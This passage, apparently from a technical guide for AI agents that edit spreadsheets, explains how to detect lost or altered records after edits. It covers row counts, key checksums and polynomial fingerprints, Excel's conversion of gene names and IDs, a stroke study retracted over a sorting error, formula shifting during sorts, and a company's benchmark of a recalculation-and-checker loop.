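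The first count has to come from the CSV file itself. If someone counts the rows after Excel has opened the file, they get 65,535. The central system also gains 65,535 records, so the counts match and the check misses the lost rows.

An agent importing a CSV file should count its records with a CSV reader rather than by counting lines, because a quoted value can contain a line break. A sheet filled exactly to row 65,536 or 1,048,576 is a strong sign that the data was cut off.

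PHE's immediate fix was to split large files. This makes comparing row counts more important, because one part can now go missing in a transfer while the others arrive. The parts' row counts have to add up to the original file's.

### Which rows to count

The number of rows in a sheet usually differs from the number of records. In the orders workbook, openpyxl's max_row property returns 8, because it includes the heading and the total. If someone has coloured a cell in row 500, max_row returns 500.

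A more useful count includes only the rows between the heading and the total that have a value in at least one input column, here A to D, which leaves out blank rows and subtotals. The agent should also count the filled cells in the key column, which identifies each record. If an edit erases Clark's order ID, the orders workbook still has six records but only five keys.

The row count before an edit should include rows hidden by a filter, unless the user asked for only the visible rows. A filter doesn't delete the rows it hides, and openpyxl reads them like any others, but copying a filtered list in Excel copies only the visible rows. If a filter hides Baker's order because its total is below 30, an agent that copies the list to a new sheet in Excel gets only the other five orders.

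The expected count depends on the edit:

| Edit | Expected number of records |
|---|---|
| Sort or filter | Same as before |
| Append a file | Old count plus the records in that file |
| Delete by a condition | Old count minus the records in the original that meet the condition |
| Remove duplicates | Number of different keys in the original, if a repeated key means a duplicate |
| Join, keeping every row of the first table | For each row, the number of matches in the second table, or one if there are none, added up |
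| Join, keeping only matches | For each row, the number of matches in the second table, added up |

Removing duplicates requires deciding what counts as a duplicate. If order 1003 appears twice with different quantities, the second row might correct the first or record another delivery. The agent can't tell which by counting rows, so it should ask the user or report both rows.

Joins are the easiest edits to get wrong. Suppose the user wants each customer's address beside their order, but the address table lists Adams twice and leaves out Frank. If the agent keeps only matching rows, the result has two rows for Adams, none for Frank and one for each of the other four customers. The row count is still six, and the orders still total 200 because Adams's and Frank's orders are both worth 30.

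The count still matches the last row of the table above because the join ran as the agent specified, but the user wanted each order once. The agent can catch the mistake by checking the address table for repeated names before the join, or by comparing the order IDs afterwards.

### Gene names that turn into dates

Identifiers can also change when no rows are lost. Biologists have had this problem for years with the short names of genes. When someone opens a list of genes in Excel, SEPT2 becomes 2 September and MARCH1 becomes 1 March.

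In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta searched for altered gene names in Excel files published alongside papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one altered name.

After the study got a lot of attention, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the problem had become less common. It searched a wider range of journals from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%). The yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%, with no clear decline.

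The second study used a different set of journals and could also detect gene names that had become five-digit numbers, so the rise from 19.6% to 30.9% doesn't show that researchers became more careless. Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so a SEPT2 entered in 2020 becomes 44076 if someone changes the cell's format from date to number. About 16% of the affected files sampled had errors of this type.

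A later check in *Gene Updater*, which describes a repair tool, found date errors in 28 (34.6%) of 81 files with gene names published in June 2022. The sample is small, and the percentage is a share of files, not papers.

Here is what happens to a list of five genes:

| Original | After opening in Excel |
|---|---|
| TP53 | TP53 |
| BRCA1 | BRCA1 |
| SEPT2 | 2-Sep |
| MARCH1 | 1-Mar |
| MARC1 | 1-Mar |

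The list still has five rows and five filled cells. The number of different names falls from five to four only because two genes became the same date. If the list had included SEPT2 without MARCH1 and MARC1, that number would have stayed the same too.

The last two rows also show that repair isn't always possible, because you can't tell from the cell whether 1-Mar was MARCH1 or MARC1. The repair tool corrected most of the affected files but failed on those that had such dates and no other description of the gene. An agent with a snapshot can restore the original names without guessing.

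Abeysooriya and colleagues recommend sorting the gene column in ascending order, which brings dates and numbers to the top. An agent can check the type of each cell instead, which is simpler. A column that contained only text before the edit should not contain a date or a number afterwards.

Searching for a fixed list of risky names is less reliable. The committee that names human genes has renamed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, but other species still have vulnerable names. The names at risk also seem to depend on the software's language. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 changed to 2 August, possibly by a copy of Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 apparently changed to a date in January, which is "tammikuu" in Finnish.

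### Lost zeros and shortened numbers

Excel makes similar changes to ordinary identifiers. Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* lists the defaults that apply when a user opens a CSV file, types or pastes:

| Original | Stored in Excel | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 00123 | 123 | Leading zeros |
| 12345678901234567890 | 12345678901234500000 | Every digit after the 15th |
| 123E5 | 12300000 | Excel read the E as "times ten to the power of" |
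| JAN1 | 1 January | Excel read the text as a date |

Credit card numbers often have 16 digits, so the last digit becomes zero. Two cards that differ only in that digit would then have the same number.

*Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* (Obstfeld, 2026) describes how altered identifiers cause problems in hospital laboratories. Rounding a long specimen number breaks the link between a result and its sample. Patient record numbers that have lost their leading zeros may no longer match those in the laboratory's system, so combining the two datasets can fail.

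Users can now turn these conversions off. MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess up* reports that the settings became broadly available in October 2023. The conversions are still on by default, so an agent working in a user's copy of Excel can't assume that the user has turned them off.

Like Excel, pandas turns 00123 into the number 123 when it reads a CSV file, unless the agent tells it to treat the column as text. An agent that avoids Excel could therefore still lose the leading zeros before it writes any cells.

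### From a list of keys to a checksum

If the agent has both versions of the file, it can compare the keys directly by counting how often each one occurs before and after the edit and listing the differences. This method is exact, shows which keys are missing, and is fast enough for most workbooks, so it should be the first choice.

A key checksum is useful when one of the lists is stored elsewhere or is too large to keep. For example, a laboratory could send a record count and a checksum with each file, and the receiving system could recompute both after loading the data. The checksum must not depend on row order, because sorting doesn't change which records are present.

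The obvious way to compute a key checksum is to add up the IDs. For the orders workbook, 1001 + 1002 + 1003 + 1004 + 1005 + 1006 = 6021. Another quick method is XOR, whose result in binary has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the IDs have a 1. The XOR of the six IDs is 7.

The sum and the XOR can both easily miss errors. If an edit replaces 1002 with 1003 and 1005 with 1004, the sum is still 6021, because one ID goes up by one and another goes down by one. The XOR is also still 7. But two orders have lost their IDs, and 1003 and 1004 now each occur twice.

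Counting the different IDs catches this, because there are now four instead of six. But if 1002 and 1005 become 1000 and 1007, all six IDs are different and the sum and XOR are again unchanged. The last row of this table uses a calculation that catches both faults:

| Check | Original | 1002 and 1005 become 1003 and 1004 | 1002 and 1005 become 1000 and 1007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of IDs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
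| Sum | 6021 | 6021 | 6021 |
| XOR | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Number of different IDs | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Product of (1000 − ID) | 720 | 864 | 0 |

The agent can also hash the keys before adding them. A hash function turns a key into a large, random-looking number, and a small change in the key gives a completely different number. An increase of one in one ID then no longer cancels a decrease of one in another.

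The agent should add the hashes rather than combine them with XOR. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues show in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* that XOR is secure only if at least one of the two lists has no repeated keys, because any number XORed with itself is zero. If a file has two rows for every order, one for the goods and one for delivery, the XOR of its hashed IDs is always zero. An edit could then give both rows of each order the same new ID without changing the checksum.

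Clarke and colleagues designed their functions to withstand an attacker, which requires a secret key in the version that uses addition. An agent checking for its own accidental errors can use an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. It shouldn't use Python's built-in hash function for text, because the results change by default each time Python starts, and comparing against a checksum saved before a restart would give a false alarm.

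### The polynomial fingerprint

The product in the last row of the table is a simple case of a polynomial fingerprint, which has a precise limit on how often it can fail. Chen and Kao's *Reducing Randomness via Irrational Numbers* credits the computer scientists Blum and Kannan with first studying the underlying problem of deciding whether two lists contain the same numbers the same number of times. Blum and Kannan wanted to check sorting programs. As UC Davis' *Lecture 11* points out, checking only that the output is in ascending order isn't enough. A program that returned 1001 six times would pass that check.

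For a list of n keys a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the polynomial is

f(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂) … (x − aₙ)

The agent picks a random number r, calculates f(r) for the original keys, and saves r and f(r). After the edit, it uses the same r to calculate f(r) for the new keys. Reordering the keys doesn't change f(r), because numbers can be multiplied in any order.

With thousands of keys, the product would be enormous, so the agent calculates modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The possible results, 0 to p − 1, form a mathematical field, in which a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero.

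Nanjing University's *高级算法 (Fall 2021)/Fingerprinting* (2021), a set of course notes on advanced algorithms, derives the error limit. Suppose for now that every key is a whole number from 0 to p − 1. The argument has four steps:

1. The keys are exactly the values of x at which f(x) is zero, and a key that occurs twice gives a repeated factor. Two different lists therefore have different polynomials, f and g.
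2. The difference f(x) − g(x) is then a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere. Its highest power of x is at most n, where n is the length of the longer list.
3. In a field, such a polynomial is zero for at most n values of x.
4. The fingerprints agree by accident only if r is one of those values. Since the agent picks r at random from p possibilities, the chance of a false pass is at most n/p.

The third step is the reason for using a prime. Modulo 8, for example, x² − 1 is zero at four values (1, 3, 5 and 7) even though its highest power is two, so the limit would no longer hold.

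For the edit that replaces 1002 and 1005 with 1003 and 1004, the difference can be worked out by hand. The two polynomials share the factors for 1001, 1003, 1004 and 1006. The remaining parts are (x − 1002)(x − 1005) and (x − 1003)(x − 1004), which expand to

x² − 2007x + 1,007,010 and x² − 2007x + 1,007,012

They differ by only 2, so

f(x) − g(x) = −2(x − 1001)(x − 1003)(x − 1004)(x − 1006)

This is zero only if x is 1001, 1003, 1004 or 1006. At x = 1000 it is −144, which matches 720 − 864 in the table. With the small prime p = 10,007, the check would miss the fault for four of the 10,007 possible values of r, within the general limit of six.

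In practice the prime can be much larger. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and 10,000 keys, the chance of a false pass is at most about one in 230 trillion. Blum and Kannan's version picked r from a much smaller range, up to 4n, and had up to a 3/4 chance of failing. Repeating it 20 times with new random numbers would reduce that to about 0.3%, but using a large prime is simpler.

Keys that contain text, or numbers larger than p, need an extra step. The course notes describe a version by Lipton that picks the prime at random. In that version, two different keys can leave the same remainder, and swapping one for the other then doesn't change the fingerprint, whatever r is. Hashing the keys first can cause the same problem. If the two lists contain 20,000 different keys between them, the chance that any two get the same number is about one in 10 billion, which is much larger than the chance of picking a bad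 r but still too small to matter for a workbook.

This code calculates the fingerprint:

```python
import hashlib, secrets

P = 2**61 - 1                          # a prime number

def label(key):
    if isinstance(key, float) and key.is_integer():
        key = int(key)                 # 1002.0 becomes 1002
    return f"{type(key).__name__}:{key}"

def number(key):
    digest = hashlib.sha256(label(key).encode()).digest()
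    return int.from_bytes(digest[:8], "big") % P

def fingerprint(keys, r):
    result = 1
    for key in keys:
        result = result * (r - number(key)) % P
    return result

r = secrets.randbelow(P)               # save this with the snapshot
```

The agent can also predict how an edit should change the fingerprint. In the simple version with r = 1000 and no hashing, adding order 1007 multiplies the fingerprint by −7, so 720 should become −5040. Deleting order 1005 instead removes the factor −5 and leaves −144. The agent can check this by multiplying −144 by −5, which gives 720 again.

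PHE began splitting large files. Multiplying the fingerprints of the parts gives the fingerprint of the whole file, as long as every part uses the same r and p. The receiving system therefore doesn't have to rejoin the parts to check that all the keys arrived.

These checks don't detect keys attached to the wrong records. If an edit swaps the IDs of Adams's order (1001) and Baker's order (1002), the sheet still contains the same keys, so the agent has to hash whole records to find the swap.

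### Comparing numbers with text

The same ID can take several forms. Excel may store it as the number 1002 or as the text "1002". When a column of whole numbers has a blank cell, pandas normally reads the numbers as decimals, so 1002 becomes 1002.0. A comparison that treats these as different keys can flag every row of an undamaged file. The agent therefore has to normalise the keys, or convert them to a common form, before comparing them.

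Normalising can also hide lost zeros. If the agent converts every ID to a number, the text 00123 and the number 123 become equal. Reading a CSV file with pandas' default settings can do this automatically, so the agent gets 123 from both versions even if only one still has the zeros.

Different conversions hide different changes:

| Original key | Edited key | Compared with types | Both as text | Both as numbers |
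|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1002 | Text "1002" | Different | Same | Same |
| Text "00123" | Number 123 | Different | Different | Same |
| Text "SEPT2" | Date 2 September | Different | Different | Not possible |

Converting to text is usually safer because it keeps the leading zeros. It also works well for comparing a workbook with a CSV file, which doesn't record types. The exception is a number whose cell format adds zeros on screen. Excel can store 123 but display 00123, so the agent has to read the cell's format to know that the user sees the full ID.

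Changing a key from a number to text can break a lookup. If Excel looks up the number 1002 and the key is stored as the text "1002", it returns #N/A. A trailing space also prevents a match, so an agent that removes spaces before comparing keys could miss why a lookup stopped working. Ignoring case is also risky if a company uses A1b and A1B for different products.

A good compromise is to calculate two fingerprints, one from the exact keys with their types and one from the normalised keys. If the exact fingerprints match, the agent can stop. If only the normalised ones match, the file probably has the right records, but the edit changed how their keys are stored. The agent should then test any formulas that look up those keys. If neither pair matches, the agent should compare the two full lists of keys to find which are missing or new.

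## Checking that a sort kept records together: a retracted stroke study

Key checksums miss a swap of two order IDs, and sorting one column without the others can mix up a whole list in the same way. In 2021, a published stroke study by a group of German researchers was retracted because of this kind of mistake.

### Lesions matched to the wrong patients

Julian Klingbeil and colleagues at the University of Leipzig Medical Center studied whether depression after a stroke depends on where the stroke damaged the brain. They compared images of patients' lesions (the damaged areas) with depression scores from about six months later. In a paper published in the journal Stroke in January 2021, they concluded that lesions in part of the left frontal lobe raised the risk of depressive symptoms and that lesions in the right hemisphere were unrelated to them.

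The group retracted the paper the same year. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *‘In hindsight the mistake was quite stupid’*, the researchers had merged the images and scores incorrectly. This paired lesions with scores at random and invalidated every association in the paper. The merge relied on codes in place of patients' names, which probably made the mismatches harder to see.

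Klingbeil told Retraction Watch that the group kept its data in secure databases but had to export it to Excel to use the statistical tools. Re-sorting some columns of an Excel sheet caused the mistake. The group found it by chance during further analyses, and when they repeated the work, the results changed completely.

Klingbeil, Brandt and colleagues (2022) published a new analysis under the retracted paper's title, *Association of Lesion Location and Depressive Symptoms Poststroke*. In *Associations of lesion location, structural disconnection, and functional diaschisis with depressive symptoms* (2023), they reported that this analysis had linked depressive symptoms to the right basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. They also reanalyzed the same 270 patients and again found significant associations only in the right hemisphere, which the retracted paper had ruled out.

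### What stays the same when one column moves

Suppose a user asks for the orders workbook sorted by customer from Z to A, and the agent sorts only B2:B7:

| Order ID | Correct customer | Customer after the sort | Line total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Adams | Frank | 30 |
| 1002 | Baker | Evans | 20 |
| 1003 | Clark | Davis | 50 |
| 1004 | Davis | Clark | 30 |
| 1005 | Evans | Baker | 40 |
| 1006 | Frank | Adams | 30 |

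All six orders now have the wrong customer. But the spreadsheet still has six records, nine formulas, an orders total of 200 and a total with tax of 240. The fingerprint of the order IDs matches because that column didn't change. A fingerprint of the customers would match too, since the column has the same six names in a different order.

The number of changed cells gives a hint here, because a correct sort would change all 24 input cells and this one changes only six. In a longer list, that number is a poor test because quantities and prices repeat, so many cells keep the same value even after a correct sort.

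A later edit can turn the mismatch into wrong totals. If the user next asks the agent to delete Evans's order, it finds Evans beside order 1002 and removes 20 instead of 40. The orders total falls to 180 when it should be 160. Only a snapshot from before the sort would reveal the mistake.

After the faulty merge in the stroke study, the lesions no longer matched the patients. When the researchers then excluded 53 patients with missing follow-ups, the mismatch slightly changed the lesion characteristics of the remaining group.

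### How Excel comes to sort part of a table

Microsoft's *Sort data in a range or table in Excel* warns that sorting a range inside a larger one separates the sorted cells from the data they belong to. According to Microsoft, current versions of Excel show a warning if the column next to the selection contains data and offer to expand the selection. Excel doesn't allow such a partial sort in a range formatted as a table. An agent that sorts with code may never see the warning, so it should specify the full range itself.

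A blank column can defeat the protection. In *Don't fall foul of these common Microsoft Excel horrors*, Hurst (2020) gives an example with students' names in one column, exam scores in another and an empty column between them. Sorting the names from A to Z leaves the scores where they were, so Frederick Ferguson's score rises from 32 to 56.

Tim_Rennard (2021) asked in *Sorting columns* whether sorting one column always moves the others with it, and a reply gave the reason. If the user selects a single cell, Excel sorts the "current region", the largest rectangle around that cell without an empty row or column. An empty column ends the region, so Excel doesn't sort the columns beyond it, and there is no data right beside the region to trigger the warning.

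If the orders workbook had an empty column between the customers and the quantities, sorting by customer would move the IDs and names together but leave the quantities and prices in place. A check of only the IDs and names would still pass, so the agent has to treat the columns on both sides of the gap as one record.

Blank rows cause a different fault, in which every record stays intact but the list ends up in the wrong order. If there is an empty row below Clark, sorting the upper part from Z to A gives Clark, Baker, Adams, then Davis, Evans, Frank. Hidden rows can have the same effect because, according to Microsoft, they don't move during a sort. If Baker's row is hidden instead, the same sort gives Frank, Baker, Evans, Davis, Clark, Adams.

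### Checking the order and the records

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes the two parts of a complete check on any sort. The output must be in the requested order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. In a workbook, an item is a whole record.

The agent can hash each record before and after the sort and compare the two collections of hashes. This code does so for the orders workbook, using recalculated copies of both versions:

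```python
import hashlib
from collections import Counter
from openpyxl import load_workbook

def orders(path):
    wb = load_workbook(path, data_only=True, read_only=True)
    return list(wb["Orders"].iter_rows(
        min_row=2, max_row=7, max_col=5, values_only=True))

def record_hash(row):
    typed = [(type(v).__name__, v) for v in row]
    return hashlib.sha256(repr(typed).encode()).hexdigest()

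before = orders("original_recalculated.xlsx")
after = orders("edited_recalculated.xlsx")

old = Counter(record_hash(row) for row in before)
new = Counter(record_hash(row) for row in after)
names = [row[1].casefold() for row in after]

print("Same records:", old == new)
print("Z to A:", all(a >= b for a, b in zip(names, names[1:])))
print("Altered:", [r for r in after if record_hash(r) not in old])
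```

If the agent sorted only the customer column, the order test passes, but the record test fails and lists all six rows as altered. If Baker's row was hidden during the sort, only the order test fails.

The code keeps the values in a record separate before hashing them. If it joined them without a separator, Evans's quantity of 1 and price of 40 would become "140", and so would a quantity of 14 and a price of 0.

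As with keys, hashes are most useful when the original data is somewhere else, as in the stroke study. The researchers could have hashed each pair of identifier and score in the database, then done the same in the Excel sheet. Any pair the sort had broken would have produced a hash that matched none from the database. They could have checked the images by hashing each identifier together with its image.

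### Order rules and tied keys

The order test has to follow the same rules as the program that did the sorting. Excel ignores case unless the user chooses a case-sensitive sort, but Python puts all capitals before lowercase letters. Without the casefold call in the code, a correct Z-to-A list with "Baker" followed by "adams" would fail the test. According to Microsoft, Excel also sorts numbers before numbers stored as text, and the order of text depends on the computer's regional settings.

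If the sort key is a formula, the agent should check the order after recalculating. Suppose it uses a library to raise Adams's quantity to 4, then sorts by line total, smallest first, using the old cached values. Adams and Davis both have a cached total of 30, so the agent may place Adams before Davis. After recalculation, Adams's total is 40 and the order is wrong.

A sort with ties has more than one correct result. Adams, Davis and Frank each have a line total of 30, so a sort by line total can put them in any of six orders. An agent that compares the result with one expected list would reject five of them. A Brown University assignment uses the same problem, with people of equal age, to teach students to test how the output relates to the input instead of comparing it with one fixed answer.

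The code above allows ties, because it only requires each name to be no later in the alphabet than the one before it. If the user asks for a second sort key, such as sorting by line total and then by customer, the agent should compare both keys together. Some users also expect tied records to keep their earlier order, for example when they sorted by date first, and the agent has to check that separately.

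### Program checking and its cost

Each result of a program can be tested without trusting the program itself. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* traces this idea to a series of articles that Manuel Blum and co-authors began in 1988. Proving that a program always works is often too difficult, and ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A checker is a separate, simpler program that examines the output of the run the user needs.

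In 1989, Blum and Kannan, whose work on comparing lists led to the polynomial fingerprint, introduced checkers that rely on random choices. Such a checker for sorting never rejects a correct sort, but has a small chance of accepting a wrong one. The same check works whether an agent sorted with Excel, pandas or its own code.

A sorting program can also provide evidence that makes its work easier to check. In an example from *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, the program returns the original position of every item along with the sorted list. The checker then applies three tests to each position:

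1. It is a whole number from 1 to the length of the list.
2. The item matches the one at that position in the original.
3. The position hasn't already appeared.

An agent can do this by numbering the rows in a temporary column before the sort. After a correct Z-to-A sort of the orders workbook, the column reads 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. If the sort moved only the customer names, the column still reads 1 to 6, and the first row fails because it has Frank where the original has Adams. The third test catches a faulty sort that returns Adams's row six times, each numbered 1, which would otherwise pass.

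The order IDs can serve the same purpose if each is unique. The agent looks up each ID in the snapshot and compares the rest of the record, which also shows which values changed. This is probably the best method for most workbooks, because it needs no extra column that the agent might forget to delete.

Early checkers could be very slow. In *Implementing a Program Checker for Linked Lists*, Deavours (1995) tested one on the Unix sort command. The command sorted 450,000 lines a minute, while the checker handled about 350 with a one-in-two chance of missing an error. Reducing that chance to about one in a million would take 20 times as long, or more than nine hours for 10,000 lines. The checker was slow because its hash functions had to multiply very long numbers.

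Deavours combined the hashes with XOR, so two identical lines would have cancelled out. To prevent this, the checker added a line number to every line before the sort and removed it afterwards.

Newer checkers add almost no running time. In *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations*, Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders (2018) added up the hashes of all items before and after a sort and compared the sums. This took 2.0 to 2.8 nanoseconds per item, or about 3.5% of the total running time for 100,000 items. The items were whole numbers and the code was highly optimised, so hashing rows in Python takes longer, but opening the workbook will usually take longer still.

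The choice of hash function affected how many faults the checker found. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders planted small errors and shortened the hashes to a few bits so that misses would be frequent enough to count. With the fast checksum CRC-32C, the checker missed an increase of one in a single number more often than the theory predicted. Tabulation hashing performed as expected. An increase of one is a realistic error in a quantity or an ID, so an agent should use a strong hash such as SHA-256, even though it is slower.

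An agent can check a sort without reading every row. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) describes a method that picks random items and searches for each as if the list were sorted. If too many items are out of place, some searches are likely to fail. But the method guarantees only that the output is close to a correct sort, which is too weak for business records. If two of 10,000 orders have swapped customers, a random sample of 100 rows has only about a 2% chance of including either.

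### Copying formula text during a scripted sort

Formulas need a separate check because a sort can keep all the inputs together and still break the calculations. A simple Python script might read each row with openpyxl, sort the rows by customer and write them back. openpyxl treats a formula as text, so Frank's formula is still =C7*D7 when his order moves to row 2. Row 7 now contains Adams's order:

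| Row | Customer | Quantity × price | Formula | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Frank | 6 × 5 | =C7*D7 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | Evans | 1 × 40 | =C6*D6 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | Davis | 10 × 3 | =C5*D5 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | Clark | 2 × 25 | =C4*D4 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 | Baker | 5 × 4 | =C3*D3 | 40 | 20 |
| 7 | Adams | 3 × 10 | =C2*D2 | 30 | 30 |

Four of the six line totals are wrong. Frank and Adams have the right amounts only because their orders are worth the same. The orders total is still 200 because the six formulas together calculate each order once.

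The results in column E are also the same, row by row, as before the sort, because the sort reversed the list and so each formula points to the order that used to be in its row. An agent that compared only the results by address would find no change.

To fix the script, the agent can use openpyxl's Translator to shift each formula to its new row. For these line totals, it could also rewrite the formula in every row. If the workbook has more complicated formulas, sorting in Excel is usually safer, though Excel has its own problems.

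### What Excel does to formulas when it sorts

When Excel moves a row during a sort, it shifts ordinary references as if the user had copied the formula. Frank's =C7*D7 becomes =C2*D2, which is correct. But a formula that refers to another row in the sorted range can give the wrong result.

Microsoft's *XL*, a support article for Excel 2.0 to Excel 97, shows this in a three-row list. Cells A1 to A3 hold 3, 2 and 1, B1 contains =A3, and B3 contains =A1. Sorting the list in ascending order moves the first row to row 3 and changes its formula to =A5, which refers to an empty cell. The last row moves to row 1, where its formula becomes #REF! because it would refer to a cell above the top of the sheet.

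The article is historical, and its advice to make all references absolute is too broad. Sorting leaves an absolute reference such as =$A$3 unchanged, but it changes the value in A3 from 1 to 3, so the formula's result still changes. In the orders workbook, absolute references in the line totals would cause the same fault as the script above.

The shifting itself still seems to happen. In *Sort function introduces errors* (2018), a user of Microsoft 365 on a Mac compared two versions of a formula after a sort had moved them from row 11 to row 13. Excel changed the ordinary reference C11 to C13, but left 'Error Demo'!C11, which included the sheet's own name, unchanged. The user called this a bug, but a reply on Microsoft's forum said it was expected.

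Better Solutions' *Bug*, a page with a 2025 copyright date, describes the same behaviour, so an agent should assume that current Excel still has it. The page says people can end up with these sheet names in their formulas without realising, and an agent that writes formulas through code could easily add them too.

If the line totals in the orders workbook were =C2*Orders!D2 and so on, then after a Z to A sort in Excel, each formula would multiply its quantity by another order's price. Frank's total would be 6 units at Adams's price of 10, or 60, and Davis's would be 10 units at Clark's price of 25, or 250. The orders total would rise from 200 to 535.

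A total of 535 is at least easy to notice. If both references had the sheet's name, as in =Orders!C2*Orders!D2, neither would shift, and the results would match the faulty script's, including the total of 200. So before sorting, the agent should search the range for references that contain the sheet's own name and remove the name.

### Formulas outside the sorted rows

Suppose cell B5 on the Summary sheet is labeled "Clark's order" and contains =Orders!E4. After a correct sort from Z to A, row 4 of the Orders sheet holds Davis's order. Excel doesn't update the reference, so B5 shows Davis's 30 instead of Clark's 50. Hashing the records on the Orders sheet can't detect this error.

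The agent can use the dependency graph to list the formulas outside the sorted rows that read cells inside them. =SUM(E2:E7) is safe because it reads every order. If a formula reads only some of the rows, the agent needs to check its label. If the label is "First order in the list", the result should change with the sort. If the label names a customer, the agent can replace the fixed reference with a lookup by order ID, provided the user allows changes to that formula.

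Some lookups also depend on how the records are sorted. Hurst notes that VLOOKUP searches for an approximate match if its fourth argument is missing. That search needs the keys in ascending order, so a formula that found order 1003 before the sort could return the wrong value or an error afterwards.

### Hashing formulas or results

For columns that contain formulas, the agent has to decide what to include in each record's hash. The choices behave differently on a correct sort and three faults, with the inputs in columns A to D included every time:

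| Included for column E | Correct sort | Customers sorted alone | Formula text copied by a script | Formulas replaced by correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Formula text | False alarm | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |
| Formula pattern | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Recalculated result | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |

Hashing the formula text is the worst choice for a sort. It rejects the correct version, where Frank's formula has changed to =C2*D2, and accepts the faulty one, where his formula is still =C7*D7.

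Comparing only formula patterns misses the fault with absolute references. A formula such as =$C$7*$D$7 keeps the same pattern when a sort moves it, but its result changes. The agent should check both patterns and results. It can compare the results by order ID with a small tolerance rather than hash them, because a tiny rounding difference produces a completely different hash.

The hash should exclude values that depend on a record's position. If column F held a running total, Frank's entry would be 200 at the bottom of the original list and 30 at the top of the sorted one, and both would be correct. The agent should check separately that each entry in that column equals the previous entry plus the line total in its own row.

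The running total's formula also matters. If F2 contains =E2 and F3 contains =F2+E3, with the same pattern down to F7, sorting in Excel moves the last formula to row 2. There it adds the heading in F1 to a number, so F2 to F6 show #VALUE! and F7 shows 30. With =SUM(E$2:E2) in F2 and the same pattern below, the start of the range stays fixed and the end moves with the row, so the running total should still be correct after the sort.

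## A recalculation loop measured on 400 tasks

A check improves a workbook only if the agent recognises a fault in its output and then repairs it. In April 2026, Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, counted how often its own agent did both on SpreadsheetBench Verified, an expert-annotated set of 400 SpreadsheetBench tasks. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes the test. Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and nobody outside the company has replicated the results.

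The agent had one attempt at each task, and every cell in the answer area had to match the reference file exactly. Cells outside that area didn't affect the score. The test therefore measures how well the agent finds wrong answers, which may differ from how well it finds damage elsewhere in the workbook.

### What the checker flagged and what it missed

The loop works like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
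2. LibreOffice recalculates every formula.
3. openpyxl reads the new values back from the file.
4. A small separate model, Leni-Cell-S, compares those values with the user's request.
5. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Opus makes a targeted fix and the small model checks again.

The loop runs at most twice. A final recalculation then leaves a cached value in every formula cell. In 397 of the 400 tasks, the agent entered the loop:

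| | Correct output | Faulty output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passed it | 357 | 32 | 389 |
| Checker flagged it | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 357 | 40 | 397 |

The agent repaired six of the eight flagged outputs. Two of the three tasks that skipped the loop were also correct, so the final score was 357 + 6 + 2 = 365 out of 400, or 91.25%.

The checker caught 8 of the 40 faults, or 20%. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. A pass from the checker also gave Leni very little information, since 91.8% of the outputs that passed were correct, compared with 89.9% of all outputs before the check.

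The six repaired outputs had faults that showed only after recalculation. In most of them, LibreOffice evaluated a formula differently than Opus had assumed, a cached value didn't match, or a format came out wrong.

Dastidar reports that 26 tasks went through the loop a second time after the agent changed its output, and that 22 of them passed. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because the checker flagged only eight outputs and the paper doesn't explain what prompted the other changes. If some of those changes followed a flag, the number of false alarms might not be zero.

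### When a check helps

Dastidar gives a formula for the chance that an output is correct after a check:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the chance that the output was correct before the check, c is the catch rate, and r is the share of flagged faults that the agent repairs. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags, and b is the share of those that the agent then breaks while trying to fix them. The first term covers correct outputs that stay correct after the check, and the second covers faulty outputs that the agent catches and repairs. The check helps if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb.

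In Leni's test f was zero, so the gain was just the second term:

40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 = 6/397 ≈ 0.015

This equals the measured gain of 1.5 percentage points, but the match doesn't confirm the formula. The 40s and 8s cancel out, so the calculation can only return the six repaired tasks that Leni had already counted.

The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a different checker. If a checker flagged 5% of correct outputs and the agent broke a third of those while trying to fix them, the loss would be 0.899 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 1.5 points, which would cancel the whole gain. The checker tested here raised no false alarms on 357 correct outputs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. At a rate below 1%, the loop would still help even if the agent broke every correct output that was flagged, because the loss would be at most 0.9 points.

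Dastidar estimates that Leni could gain up to 8 points from a better catch rate but at most 0.5 from a better repair rate. Gaining all 8 would require the agent to repair all 32 missed faults. At the measured repair rate of 75%, it would repair 24, which adds 6 points.

The formula also predicts that checks matter more in long tasks. If each of ten dependent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Checking every step with Leni's catch and repair rates would raise that to about 65%, or to about 82% if the catch rate were 80%. This prediction is untested. On GAIA, a benchmark with long chains of tool use, the loop added only about one point, and the score without the loop is Leni's estimate.

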